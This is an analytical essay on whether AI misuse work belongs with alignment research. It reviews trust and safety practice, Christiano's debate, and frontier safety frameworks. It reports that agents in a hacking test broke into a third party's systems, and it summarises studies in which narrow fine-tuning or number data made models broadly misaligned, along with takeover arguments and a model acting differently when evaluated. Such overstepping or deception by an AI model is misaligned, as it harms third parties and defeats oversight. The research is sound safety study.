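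In the same podcast, David Sullivan of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership was asked what he would tell Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He described three groups inside AI companies. One studies extreme risks from the most advanced models, another works on bias and accountability under the name "responsible AI", and the third is trust and safety. He didn't think they were talking to each other or getting enough attention when companies made decisions. He suspected that some companies expected to get their products right from the start, and so saw less need for people to monitor what happens afterwards and enforce the rules.

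Sullivan gave no examples and was describing these companies from outside. His suspicion is at least plausible, though, because a team that believes it has trained a model to refuse every harmful request has little reason to plan for the ones that get through.

Several of these advocates would benefit if companies took their advice. Sullivan recommended his own partnership's standard, admitting to "a tiny bit of self-promotion". Magid (2026) reports in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* that nearly 1,400 people attended the profession's conference in July, and that many of them now work on the safety of AI platforms, so careers are at stake too. Vykhrest, who has moved to a French centre for AI safety, is a partial exception. Alignment researchers also have jobs and grants to protect, and the advocates' interests don't make their argument wrong. But those interests are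 a reason to look for evidence beyond the advocates' confidence in their own experience.

### What 43 experts expected

Some evidence comes from *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, by Patrick Gage Kelley and four colleagues. Between March 2024 and January 2025 they held five workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. Each workshop covered one kind of harm: child abuse, election interference, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism. Over six hours, the participants described memorable experiences with generative AI, had a short lesson on how it works, predicted changes in their field, and discussed what attackers might do. Most workshops ended with participants writing an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which AI reduced the harm they worked on.

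All five groups expected attackers to benefit first. A romance scammer who used to write to a few people by hand can now supervise chatbots writing to many more. Teenagers can make fake nude pictures without knowing how to use Photoshop. One prompt can produce disinformation in ten languages. The experts on extremism had seen image generators used to blend fragments of terrorist propaganda into landscapes, which followers recognised but moderation systems missed.

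The participants hoped that defenders would catch up. AI could check posts in languages for which platforms have no moderators, and spare reviewers some of the worst material. One participant imagined a "comforting mommybot" that would guide the target of a harassment campaign through each site's reporting forms and read the abuse for her. The same participant admitted to enjoying the easy bans. Another feared that software would take over the obvious hate speech and leave human moderators with coded remarks that look harmless on a spreadsheet, and that executives would then see no reason to keep the moderators.

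Their forecasts varied most by type of harm. The scam experts thought the contest between criminals and investigators would continue much as before, since both would work faster. The election experts expected a fairly modest effect because they were already overwhelmed. The child safety experts expected AI to overwhelm their defences, because a database of known images is no help against an endless supply of new ones. One of them reported workload increases of "a couple of hundred percent" a year while resources stagnated.

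This is a problem for the argument from experience, because image matching is among the field's most reliable methods. OpenAI is trying to fill this gap with a new classifier for unseen images, which relies on the same technology that created the gap.

Four of the study's five authors work for Google, which hosted the workshops, and the participants knew of its involvement. There was only one group for each kind of harm. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have influenced what people said. Participants were asked for an optimistic story, so their hopes for defence are weaker evidence than their fears. The last workshop took place almost two years ago, before the current models. More importantly, the study didn't compare these experts' methods with anyone else's. It is good evidence that they understand the abuse, but much weaker evidence that their methods should take priority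 over training the model better.

Several participants had views on priorities. One complained that companies were spending time and money on what they would build in the next ten years and how they would reach artificial general intelligence, when they could "solve the problems that we have today".

### When the service writes the text

Unlike a social network, which carries threats that its users write, a chatbot may write the threat itself. Even people who sell trust and safety expertise concede that this difference matters. Katia Potapov recruits members for the Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 companies against online child abuse. Potapov writes in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that a generative AI service is "part of the production process" when someone uses it to make a coercive script or a cloned voice.

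Facebook could delete the man's post about his former partner, but it could not make him less willing to write another. A developer can change what its model will write by training it with methods from alignment research, and trust and safety has no comparable tradition of training the author.

Advocates of the trust and safety case can reply that someone still has to decide what the model should refuse, and that they have more practice than anyone at writing such rules. They also know that harmful text often looks innocent. Potapov gives the example of sextortion, in which a criminal blackmails someone over sexual images. The messages may contain nothing explicit, so she recommends classifiers that look for patterns such as coercion and escalation rather than for forbidden words.

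The objection probably matters more for some kinds of abuse than for others. A propagandist with a thousand well-written posts still needs an audience, and a platform can deny him one. The man already has the phone number and needs only a week of frightening messages. Writing them is most of what he has to do, so how the developer trained the model matters much more in his case.

### Conversations that nobody else sees

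Anyone who reads a threat on a social network can report it. In a private chat, the man is the only person who sees what he asked for. Chatbots are also harder for outside researchers to study. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, points out that researchers can study a social network by collecting what its algorithm shows to the public. To study a chatbot, they may have to ask users to donate their conversations.

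The company itself, though, can see plans and drafts that would never appear on a social network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", which is how a fraud team works. One case from OpenAI's February report shows how an account's history can expose a campaign that a refusal did not stop. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

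That user carelessly pasted the evidence into the chat. Someone who asks for a single threatening message leaves much less of a pattern, and a banned user can open another account. Monitoring chats closely is also more intrusive than monitoring a public network because, as Belli notes, people tell chatbots secrets and medical details. Even with access to the chats, a company may not read them in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

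### One model, many products

A platform's trust and safety team usually looks after one service, but a developer may license the same model to thousands of businesses. Sullivan thinks this is a reason to focus on the businesses. He told Frazier and colleagues that the constant talk about models was "a distraction", since people use the technology through products, such as a companion app or an assistant in Google's office software. A companion app for adults and a homework helper need different rules, and the company running each one knows its users better than the developer does.

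This works only if that company is honest and has someone to do the job. The network behind Klub Romantis included a business customer that had connected OpenAI's models to its own software. The criminals ran that software themselves, so it was up to OpenAI to ban them. An honest start-up with six employees may have no trust and safety team.

Iyer disagreed with Sullivan during the podcast, arguing that fixing a problem early is generally more robust than patching it later. He gave the example of models that flatter their users. A developer that trains a model to flatter less improves every product built on it, without relying on each customer to notice the problem. Sullivan is right that many rules belong with the product, but he goes too far in calling the model a distraction.

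Abuse can also pass through several companies' products, so no one company sees enough to recognise it. Potapov describes a criminal who writes a script with one tool, imitates a trusted person's voice with another and fabricates evidence with a third. She proposes that companies warn each other. Lantern, which the Tech Coalition runs for child abuse cases, has handled more than two million signals and supported over 350,000 enforcement actions. These figures don't show how many children it protected. Lantern also wouldn't cover a criminal who used those three tools to defraud a pensioner.

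### Harms without a precedent

Vykhrest accepts that some of the problems are new. She writes that social media spread what users had made, while the most advanced AI systems "actively generate, decide and act". An AI agent that pursues a goal on its own has no close equivalent on a social network. Potapov likewise calls a companion chatbot with a lasting memory "a categorically different risk surface" from one that forgets each conversation, because the user may come to depend on it emotionally.

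Some of these cases are hard to place in Stamos's scheme. The extremism experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops knew of chatbots that had encouraged users who talked of carrying out attacks, although nobody had built the chatbots to radicalise anyone. The users intended to do harm, but the chatbots encouraged them because developers had made the models too supportive. Banning the users would not fix the models, as was also true in the California case.

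The advocates' best reply is that platforms were constantly surprised too. Tripod hadn't planned for child abuse images, and YouTube had no rule for the video of the Egyptian protester. Trust and safety teams learned to notice a new kind of harm in users' complaints, write a rule for it and revise the rule when it went wrong. AI companies need people who can do that, and alignment research has not trained many. But someone can have that experience without knowing how to train a model to stop flattering people, or whether its answer to a question about a virus is dangerous.

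## The case for keeping misuse apart from alignment

Many alignment researchers would gladly leave abuse to people with experience of it. They think that stopping users from getting offensive or dangerous text out of a model is a different problem from making an AI try to do what its designers intend, and that merging the two harms both. This view combines three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others:

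- The problems differ in concept, because a model can do exactly what its designers intend and still help someone cause harm.
- The work does not transfer, so keeping chatbots polite teaches nobody how to control a much more capable system.
- A shared label costs public support, because people who resent a chatbot's refusals come to resent research on catastrophic risk as well.

### Two meanings of "safety"

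A September 2022 post on LessWrong argued that companies were eroding public support for AI safety by blocking users' requests and calling the blocks AI safety. OpenAI, for instance, had banned people from making or editing realistic faces with its image generator, DALL-E, and had presented the ban as a way to minimise risk. The writer suspected that companies mostly feared lawsuits, and collected tweets as evidence that the public had begun to dismiss the field as censorship.

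The tweets were weak evidence of public opinion. Readers pointed out that none had reached 1,000 likes, and one said it was easy to find two opposing tweets for each one in the post. Some of the post's advice was also awkward. It recommended removing sexual images from the training data instead of refusing requests for them, partly because users would find removal less oppressive. One reader thought this amounted to advice on censoring people without their noticing, and wanted companies to make their blocks obvious.

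Another reader traced some of the confusion to the word "safety", which companies like YouTube already used as a term covering things like pornography and racism. This reader thought the two meanings had probably come to share a word by accident, and that people worried about extinction should find a different one. Someone suggested "security". Someone else replied that boat security means stopping thieves from taking the boat, while boat safety means stopping passengers from falling off it, and that alignment was more like boat safety. The response was that advanced AI, unlike a boat, can think, so the AI is itself an adversary.

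Some people in the field later switched to the term "AI security". This is better evidence than the tweets that a shared label can cause problems, although they were responding to American politics and the word they replaced was "safety" rather than "alignment".

One argument in the post counts against separating the problems. The post warned that a filter only hides a fault, because a model that can produce a harmful answer is not aligned even if the user never sees the answer. If that is right, preventing harmful answers is part of alignment, and companies were doing it badly. One reader had heard a manager on OpenAI's safety team argue that research on making models withhold certain outputs could produce insights for alignment in general.

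### Christiano's distinction

Paul Christiano made a more careful case in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, he described his field as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. His 2018 definition had said "operator" instead of "designer", and the new word gives the company priority over the user. So his examples of misalignment in existing systems include helping users break the law when the company would prefer otherwise.

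By this standard, a model that breaks its developer's rules by writing the man's threats is misaligned, so Christiano's distinction leaves some misuse within alignment. Getting a model to follow a rule against threats is an alignment problem, but deciding what the rule should say is not. Christiano wrote that if the technical work succeeded, developers could decide whether their systems produced sexual content or gave opinions on politics. Customers could then choose among those systems, and legislators could set limits. He had his own views on these decisions but did not think it was his business as an alignment researcher to push for them.

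His one exception was that developers should not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%. One reader suggested that the title should have said alignment is distinct from *how people use it* in the near term, which describes the argument better.

The distinction is harder to maintain inside a company, where the same training teaches a model to follow both instructions and rules. *Desired behaviors*, an article on how machine learning researchers came to speak of human values, quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who want a model to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". Because the goal includes "safely", the company's view of harm is part of what the model is trained to follow.

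Christiano's practical worry was that companies would use alignment to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who found them frustrating would turn against alignment itself. A reader thought this was already happening. Stability AI had delayed Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator, to retrain it without sexual images, and some annoyed users had decided to train their own models. The reader knew of one expensive machine bought for this purpose and had heard rumours of a second, which is too little evidence to show that many people reacted this way. If many did, a measure against misuse would increase the number of models that nobody supervises.

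A reader raised a deeper objection by asking when such a backlash would be likely. If customers could easily find an AI that suited them, they would have little to be angry about. A serious backlash would require a few large companies to control all the best models. But then people might reasonably fear alignment itself, since it would give those companies reliable control over something very powerful.

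Christiano expected competition to keep developers' profits reasonable, and saw no strong reason why developers should end up much more powerful than their suppliers. He also thought that anyone who disliked how others used AI should oppose those uses, or oppose AI development, rather than hope that nobody could control AI. The reader replied that companies could gain great cultural power without fixing prices, by training the same ideology into all their models.

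### Casper's reply and Christiano's answer

Casper shared the worry about a backlash but thought that researchers concerned with extinction should do more about present harms, because these matter in themselves, as poverty and disease do. He also found it hard to imagine the world dealing well with them without developing tools and laws that would help later. To limit the misuse of text and image generators, for example, governments would have to define harm in law and give victims some recourse. He expected the resulting bureaucracy to hinder riskier future systems, and he saw this as an advantage.

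His other reason was political. He thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that existential safety researchers lost more support by neglecting present problems than they did when companies made dull chatbots. But the evidence he described was several recent conversations with people who felt that the field dismissed them. One commenter argued the opposite, saying that the engineers who build AI regard campaigners on bias as annoying scolds, and that existential safety researchers should keep their distance from those campaigners. The two could both be right, since they had different allies in mind.

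Christiano agreed with Casper's main points and said that some near-term applications might deserve top priority, but he did not want his own work to be misunderstood. His research organisation, ARC, was studying a form of anomaly detection for two hypothetical faults in very capable systems. In the first, a system reports what a human would believe instead of what is true. In the second, a system recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act. An engineer who judged this work by its value to self-driving cars would find many of the technical choices strange, and Christiano thought it would be somewhat dishonest to accept support on that basis. He also expected the regulations for catastrophic risk to be extremely different from those for discrimination or autonomous weapons.

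Casper was not convinced, arguing that any misaligned model has some set of inputs that make it do bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that would find only those inputs. Another participant suggested a lie detector for AI as an example of such a tool, since a car that drives badly is not choosing to hide its ability to drive well. Casper answered that the underlying technique could detect other things too.

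Whether the work transfers seems to depend on the kind of work. A lie detector would not stop a model from writing the threats the man requested, because the model would not be lying to anyone. Christiano allowed that research on adversarial training, where developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to resist them, more plausibly serves ordinary reliability too. This training is also an obvious defence against jailbreaks. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further and argues that lessons from current models apply to more powerful ones. It also doubts that a method that shows no sign of working now will succeed later.

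### When one bad habit spreads

Researchers have since examined the connection more directly through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. If harmful content and misalignment were completely unrelated, fine-tuning a model to misbehave on one narrow subject should not change how it behaves on everything else.

Misbehaviour that a model learns in one task can spread to unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, in answer to questions unrelated to code.

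In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers with the help of a model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and then asked each copy 44 questions from outside the training. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment, but training on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when reading through training data.

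To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning:

1. A program called a sparse autoencoder split the activity into about 2.1 million components, many of which people can interpret.
2. The researchers selected the 1,000 components whose activity had risen in a way that looked interesting, and artificially strengthened each in the original model.
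3. They kept the ten that had the most control over misaligned behaviour.

One of the ten, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it improved the behaviour of the fine-tuned copies. In a separate experiment, the team made a reasoning model misaligned by rewarding it for bad answers, and the model sometimes mentioned in its written reasoning that it was playing a character. One of these characters was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak role that users had invented to get round refusals.

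Someone could cause such a change on purpose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that the effect gives bad actors an easy way to misalign a model "across the board". Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer could train one on wrong answers that look innocuous enough to pass a check for harmful material.

The training examples may not even contain readable text. In one experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a content reviewer would have found nothing to object to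 in them.

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots may be especially vulnerable. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes fine-tuning one on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was labeled as the better one. On seven subjects outside the training, the model went from never preferring the harmful answer to preferring it in 86% to 97% of cases. Its general ability fell by less than 5.5 points, so a routine quality test might have missed the problem. Ordinary mistakes by raters would be far less consistent than these pairs, but the experiment suggests that a company cannot safely assume its ratings on one sensitive topic will affect only that topic.

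### Evidence that keeps them apart

Misuse and misalignment remain distinct despite these findings, because a model can be willing to help with nearly anything without being broadly misaligned, as the conceptual claim implies. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of faults in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not generally malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong answers affected this version about as much as the ordinary one. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead, models without refusal training became substantially more misaligned than models with it, so refusal training may give some protection.

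Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. Their score is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that a model used up:

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards, the score would be 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 is the worst possible.

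Deception increased in all eight models, though only trivially in one, and averaged between 0.33 and 0.64 in the other seven. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons changed least, with no model averaging above 0.18. Average refusal rates barely moved, ranging from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about four. Domingues and colleagues call emergent misalignment "related but distinct" from the loss of refusals, and their figures support this. Dishonesty, which alignment researchers have long worried about, spread most, and help with the weapons that worry people most about misuse spread least.

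The models varied widely around these averages, however. The most susceptible, Ministral-3-14B, scored 0.64 for dangerous content, although part of this may reflect a general loss of ability. The least susceptible, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual design. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

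Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give another reason for caution. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

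Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that all misaligned models share one internal "direction" that a developer could remove. In one test, they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the medical model worse. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad training always brings out the same harmful persona, though Li and colleagues studied different models from Wang and colleagues and used a different method.

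The damage is also fairly easy to repair. Training GPT-4o on about 200 good examples was enough to suppress it, even when the examples came from an unrelated subject. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that further training made misaligned models much less harmful. Before that training, the models produced stereotypes, discriminatory content, incitement to violence and hazardous advice, which a content moderator would recognise at once.

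On this evidence, the claim that the work does not transfer is too strong. People who choose training examples for a content policy may be changing how honest the model is on other subjects, so they need to know what alignment researchers know about fine-tuning. But all of these experiments trained a model to do something bad. They don't show that training a model to refuse to write threats would make a far more capable system trustworthy, and anyone who defends making chatbots inoffensive as alignment research would need evidence of that. The experiments also don't bear on work such as banning accounts or deciding what counts as harassment, and the claim remains plausible there.

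### When alignment serves the wrong people

If alignment succeeds, it may make misuse worse. Christiano's sceptical reader had touched on this by asking who would control well-aligned systems, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop it into a full argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI):

1. Such a system could dominate humanity if its goals led it to try.
2. If it is misaligned, it would have a reason to take control from people, because power helps with nearly any goal, as Bostrom had argued.
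3. If it is aligned with some group, it pursues what that group wants. The group could use it to subjugate everyone else, and plausibly no human being deserves trust with so much power.
4. Nobody can carry out a long plan with a system they cannot direct, so deliberate misuse on this scale requires a fair degree of alignment.
5. Many current alignment techniques give whoever applies them fine control over a model's behaviour, whatever their purpose.
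6. Those techniques therefore plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely while making a takeover by the system itself less likely.

Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned system would seek extreme power, because moderate power might serve most goals just as well and specialised methods might serve them better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could take control with little effort, and that for some goals, such as maximising pleasure, more power is always useful. They add that a system could pursue power alongside better methods, much as people look after their general health even though drinking water matters more to their survival.

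Another objection is that AGI might not pursue a fixed goal, but instead follow competing habits from training that apply only in certain situations. The reply is that such a system could probably still plan, and would then work out that power is useful. Even if it couldn't plan, training might reward habits that lead to power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that such a system may be less dangerous, and claim only that the risk remains substantial.

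The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that aligned AGI does what its operators want by definition, so misuse follows from the idea of alignment itself. "Misalignment or Misuse? The AGI Alignment Tradeoff" argues that a system could in principle be aligned with *everyone* whose interests count morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. The paper adds that alignment comes in degrees. A system might share people's goals well enough not to seize power, yet not follow their changing instructions closely enough to carry out a long criminal plan. The paper therefore describes the relation between misalignment and misuse as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances rather than a strict dilemma.

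The practical part of the argument depends on who can use each technique. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try a jailbreak. Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires at least permission to fine-tune the model. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, for example to make it more or less honest, requires access to the model itself. Developers have all of this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Anthropic's researchers admitted in their *Constitutional AI* paper that their method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

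Developers also train models to be harmless, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge as a counterweight, but they point out that a model without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less useful to a criminal. They also consider a very capable system with the goal of resisting misuse, which would probably succeed. However, customers may not want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after release, which would also let anyone who gains control of such a system redirect it.

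The fine-tuning experiments support the premise about control, since fairly small sets of examples pushed models in either direction. The premise that misuse requires alignment is less secure for systems other than AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves mention specialised AI systems that can predict new, highly toxic chemicals. Presumably a poisoner could use one without anyone having aligned it with human values.

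Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that misuse and misalignment are different problems, but their argument is a problem for the division of labour Christiano proposed. He would leave decisions about the use of AI to developers, customers and legislators. In the worst cases they describe, the developer misuses the system or a government forces it to. Trust and safety teams are poorly placed to prevent this because they work for the developer.

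Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that researchers should abandon alignment, since its benefits may outweigh the added risk. They favour work that is less likely to help malicious users, such as making models behave reliably when someone tries to trick them. They also favour measures that should reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, including independent risk assessments before release. They want technical alignment papers to include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people could use the method, which would make assessing misuse a routine part of an alignment researcher's job.

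## The case for treating catastrophic misuse as a separate class

As a compromise, the leading AI developers sort misuse by how much damage it could do. A few kinds, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons and with large cyberattacks, fall under a frontier safety framework, a document that ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards. Fraud, harassment, propaganda and most other misuse fall under the usage policy. The case of the man who wants to frighten his former partner would fall under the usage policy even if there were a thousand like it.

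Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the frameworks share, such as plans for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Usage policies rarely need such a plan, because a company can ban a fraudster without stopping work on the model.

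### Why correcting errors can come too late

Suppose a company's defences stop 99% of attempts to misuse its model. If 10,000 people try to use it for a refund scam, about 100 succeed, the company studies how they did it, and banks can repay many of the victims. If 100 people seek help with a lethal pathogen, and each independently has a 1% chance of getting that help, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance of an attack is lower, because getting an answer from a model is still a long way from having a weapon. But a failure rate that could be good for fraud prevention would still be alarming for pathogens, because a company that waits for a successful attempt to reveal a weakness may discover it only after thousands of people have died.

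OpenAI has written this argument into its rules. One of its conditions for tracking a danger in advance is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI also accepts that experience with released models, the main source of knowledge for a trust and safety team, reveals little about "harms that have never been realized". It made a similar point in its first framework, which called for "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it was safe to go on.

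The argument for separating the two classes depends on scale as well as irreversibility. If the man kills his former partner, nobody can reverse that either, but one biological attack could do more harm than all of a company's earlier mistakes together.

If a model fails to refuse a dangerous request, the company may still have time to prevent an attack. Making a pathogen takes laboratory work, which leaves some time between the model's answer and an attack, and OpenAI counts catching the user in that time as a possible safeguard.

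### From a threshold to a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm and if tests can measure it. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

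Three capabilities met these conditions in April 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last need not involve misuse. OpenAI worries that a model that speeds up AI research could outpace people's ability to control it, which is a concern of alignment researchers. The framework therefore groups helping someone poison people with losing control of a model, because both could be catastrophic, even though perhaps only the first has a person to blame.

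Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. **The threshold.** A model counts as High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without a person.
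2. **The test.** Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, since an attacker might get round the refusals. Questions from experts cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Automated tests come first, and laboratory studies or outside specialists may follow. (Measuring uplift, or how much the model adds to a person's other means, is a difficult subject of its own.)
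3. **The finding.** The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
4. **The safeguard.** A High model needs protection against misuse before release. OpenAI can argue that the refusals hold, that monitoring will catch malicious users in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. It also has to protect the model's parameters from theft.
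5. **The decision.** The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

For a Critical model, the framework told OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards.

The comparison with 2021 stops the High threshold from rising as other companies' chatbots make dangerous knowledge easier to get. But another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

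Anthropic first put its rules to serious use in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the third step on a scale modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but its policy required them for any model that it could not show to be well below the threshold for that level. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing because it expected models to come near the threshold soon. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under level 2.

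The new measures against misuse were deliberately narrow. Classifiers checked the model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they would not have affected a request for frightening text messages. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of instructions, and did not try to withhold single facts such as the formula for sarin.

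The security measures did more for ordinary victims, at least indirectly, because anyone who stole the model's parameters could run it without monitoring and use it for harassment as easily as for weapons. Anthropic used more than 100 controls to protect the parameters from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. The parameters make up a very large file, so the limit gives the company time to notice a theft in progress.

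### The rules at the end of 2026

Both companies have since changed how their rules work. Early versions of Anthropic's policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Version 3.0 relied much more on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, in which the company argues its case. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, covers the AI Safety Levels in an appendix.

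The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. Both points are fair. Outsiders can tell fairly easily whether a company has broken a fixed rule, but judging whether a risk report is sound is much harder. Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026 by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review of the reports and approve the reviewers.

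OpenAI kept its April 2025 thresholds. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher one, Critical, for hacking rather than biology. The company had also had an accident in which AI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into a third party's systems. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some training and described an approach that would go beyond the existing framework.

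On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company still judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Separate classifiers and monitoring were meant to catch requests that the model did not refuse, though determined attackers can sometimes defeat those too.

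This episode partly supports the compromise but also shows a weakness in it. OpenAI delayed parts of a valuable product, partly because of a danger it had defined more than a year earlier and partly because of the accident. But it seems to have worked out much of its practice for Critical models while building the first one. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet on August 18 it was still promising a revision. On September 28, after Astra's release, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the safety documentation that OpenAI now wanted before any frontier training run continued, and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 with an account of OpenAI's safeguards from research to release.

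### How persuasion changed regimes

OpenAI's first framework scored models on four kinds of risk, which Stamos lists as cyber, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The second framework removed persuasion, leaving it mostly to the methods of a usage policy. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would address persuasion through its published rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

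OpenAI gave two main reasons. Persuasion did not fit the new criteria, and many of its problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws the company was supporting in Florida and California on marking where AI content comes from.

The framework did not explain which of the criteria persuasion failed. A propaganda campaign usually takes weeks, which gives people time to answer it, so the harm may not be irremediable, but courts very rarely order a new election. The test for new harms does not settle the question either, because OpenAI counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a scale or cost that was out of reach in 2021. Fluent propaganda in ten languages from one prompt might well qualify.

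Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and quoted the AI policy researcher Shyam Krishna, who said the company "appears to be shifting its approach". OpenAI also left persuasion out of the framework's Research Categories, a list of capabilities it studies because they could cause severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria for tracking. This omission is harder to defend than the decision to stop tracking persuasion, because a problem may need a response both from society and from the company whose model writes the propaganda.

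OpenAI's best argument is practical. The Chinese influence campaign against Japan's prime minister was discovered because a user asked ChatGPT to edit reports about it, and testing how persuasively the model writes would not have revealed the campaign. A campaign's success also depends on accounts and audiences, which the developer cannot test before release.

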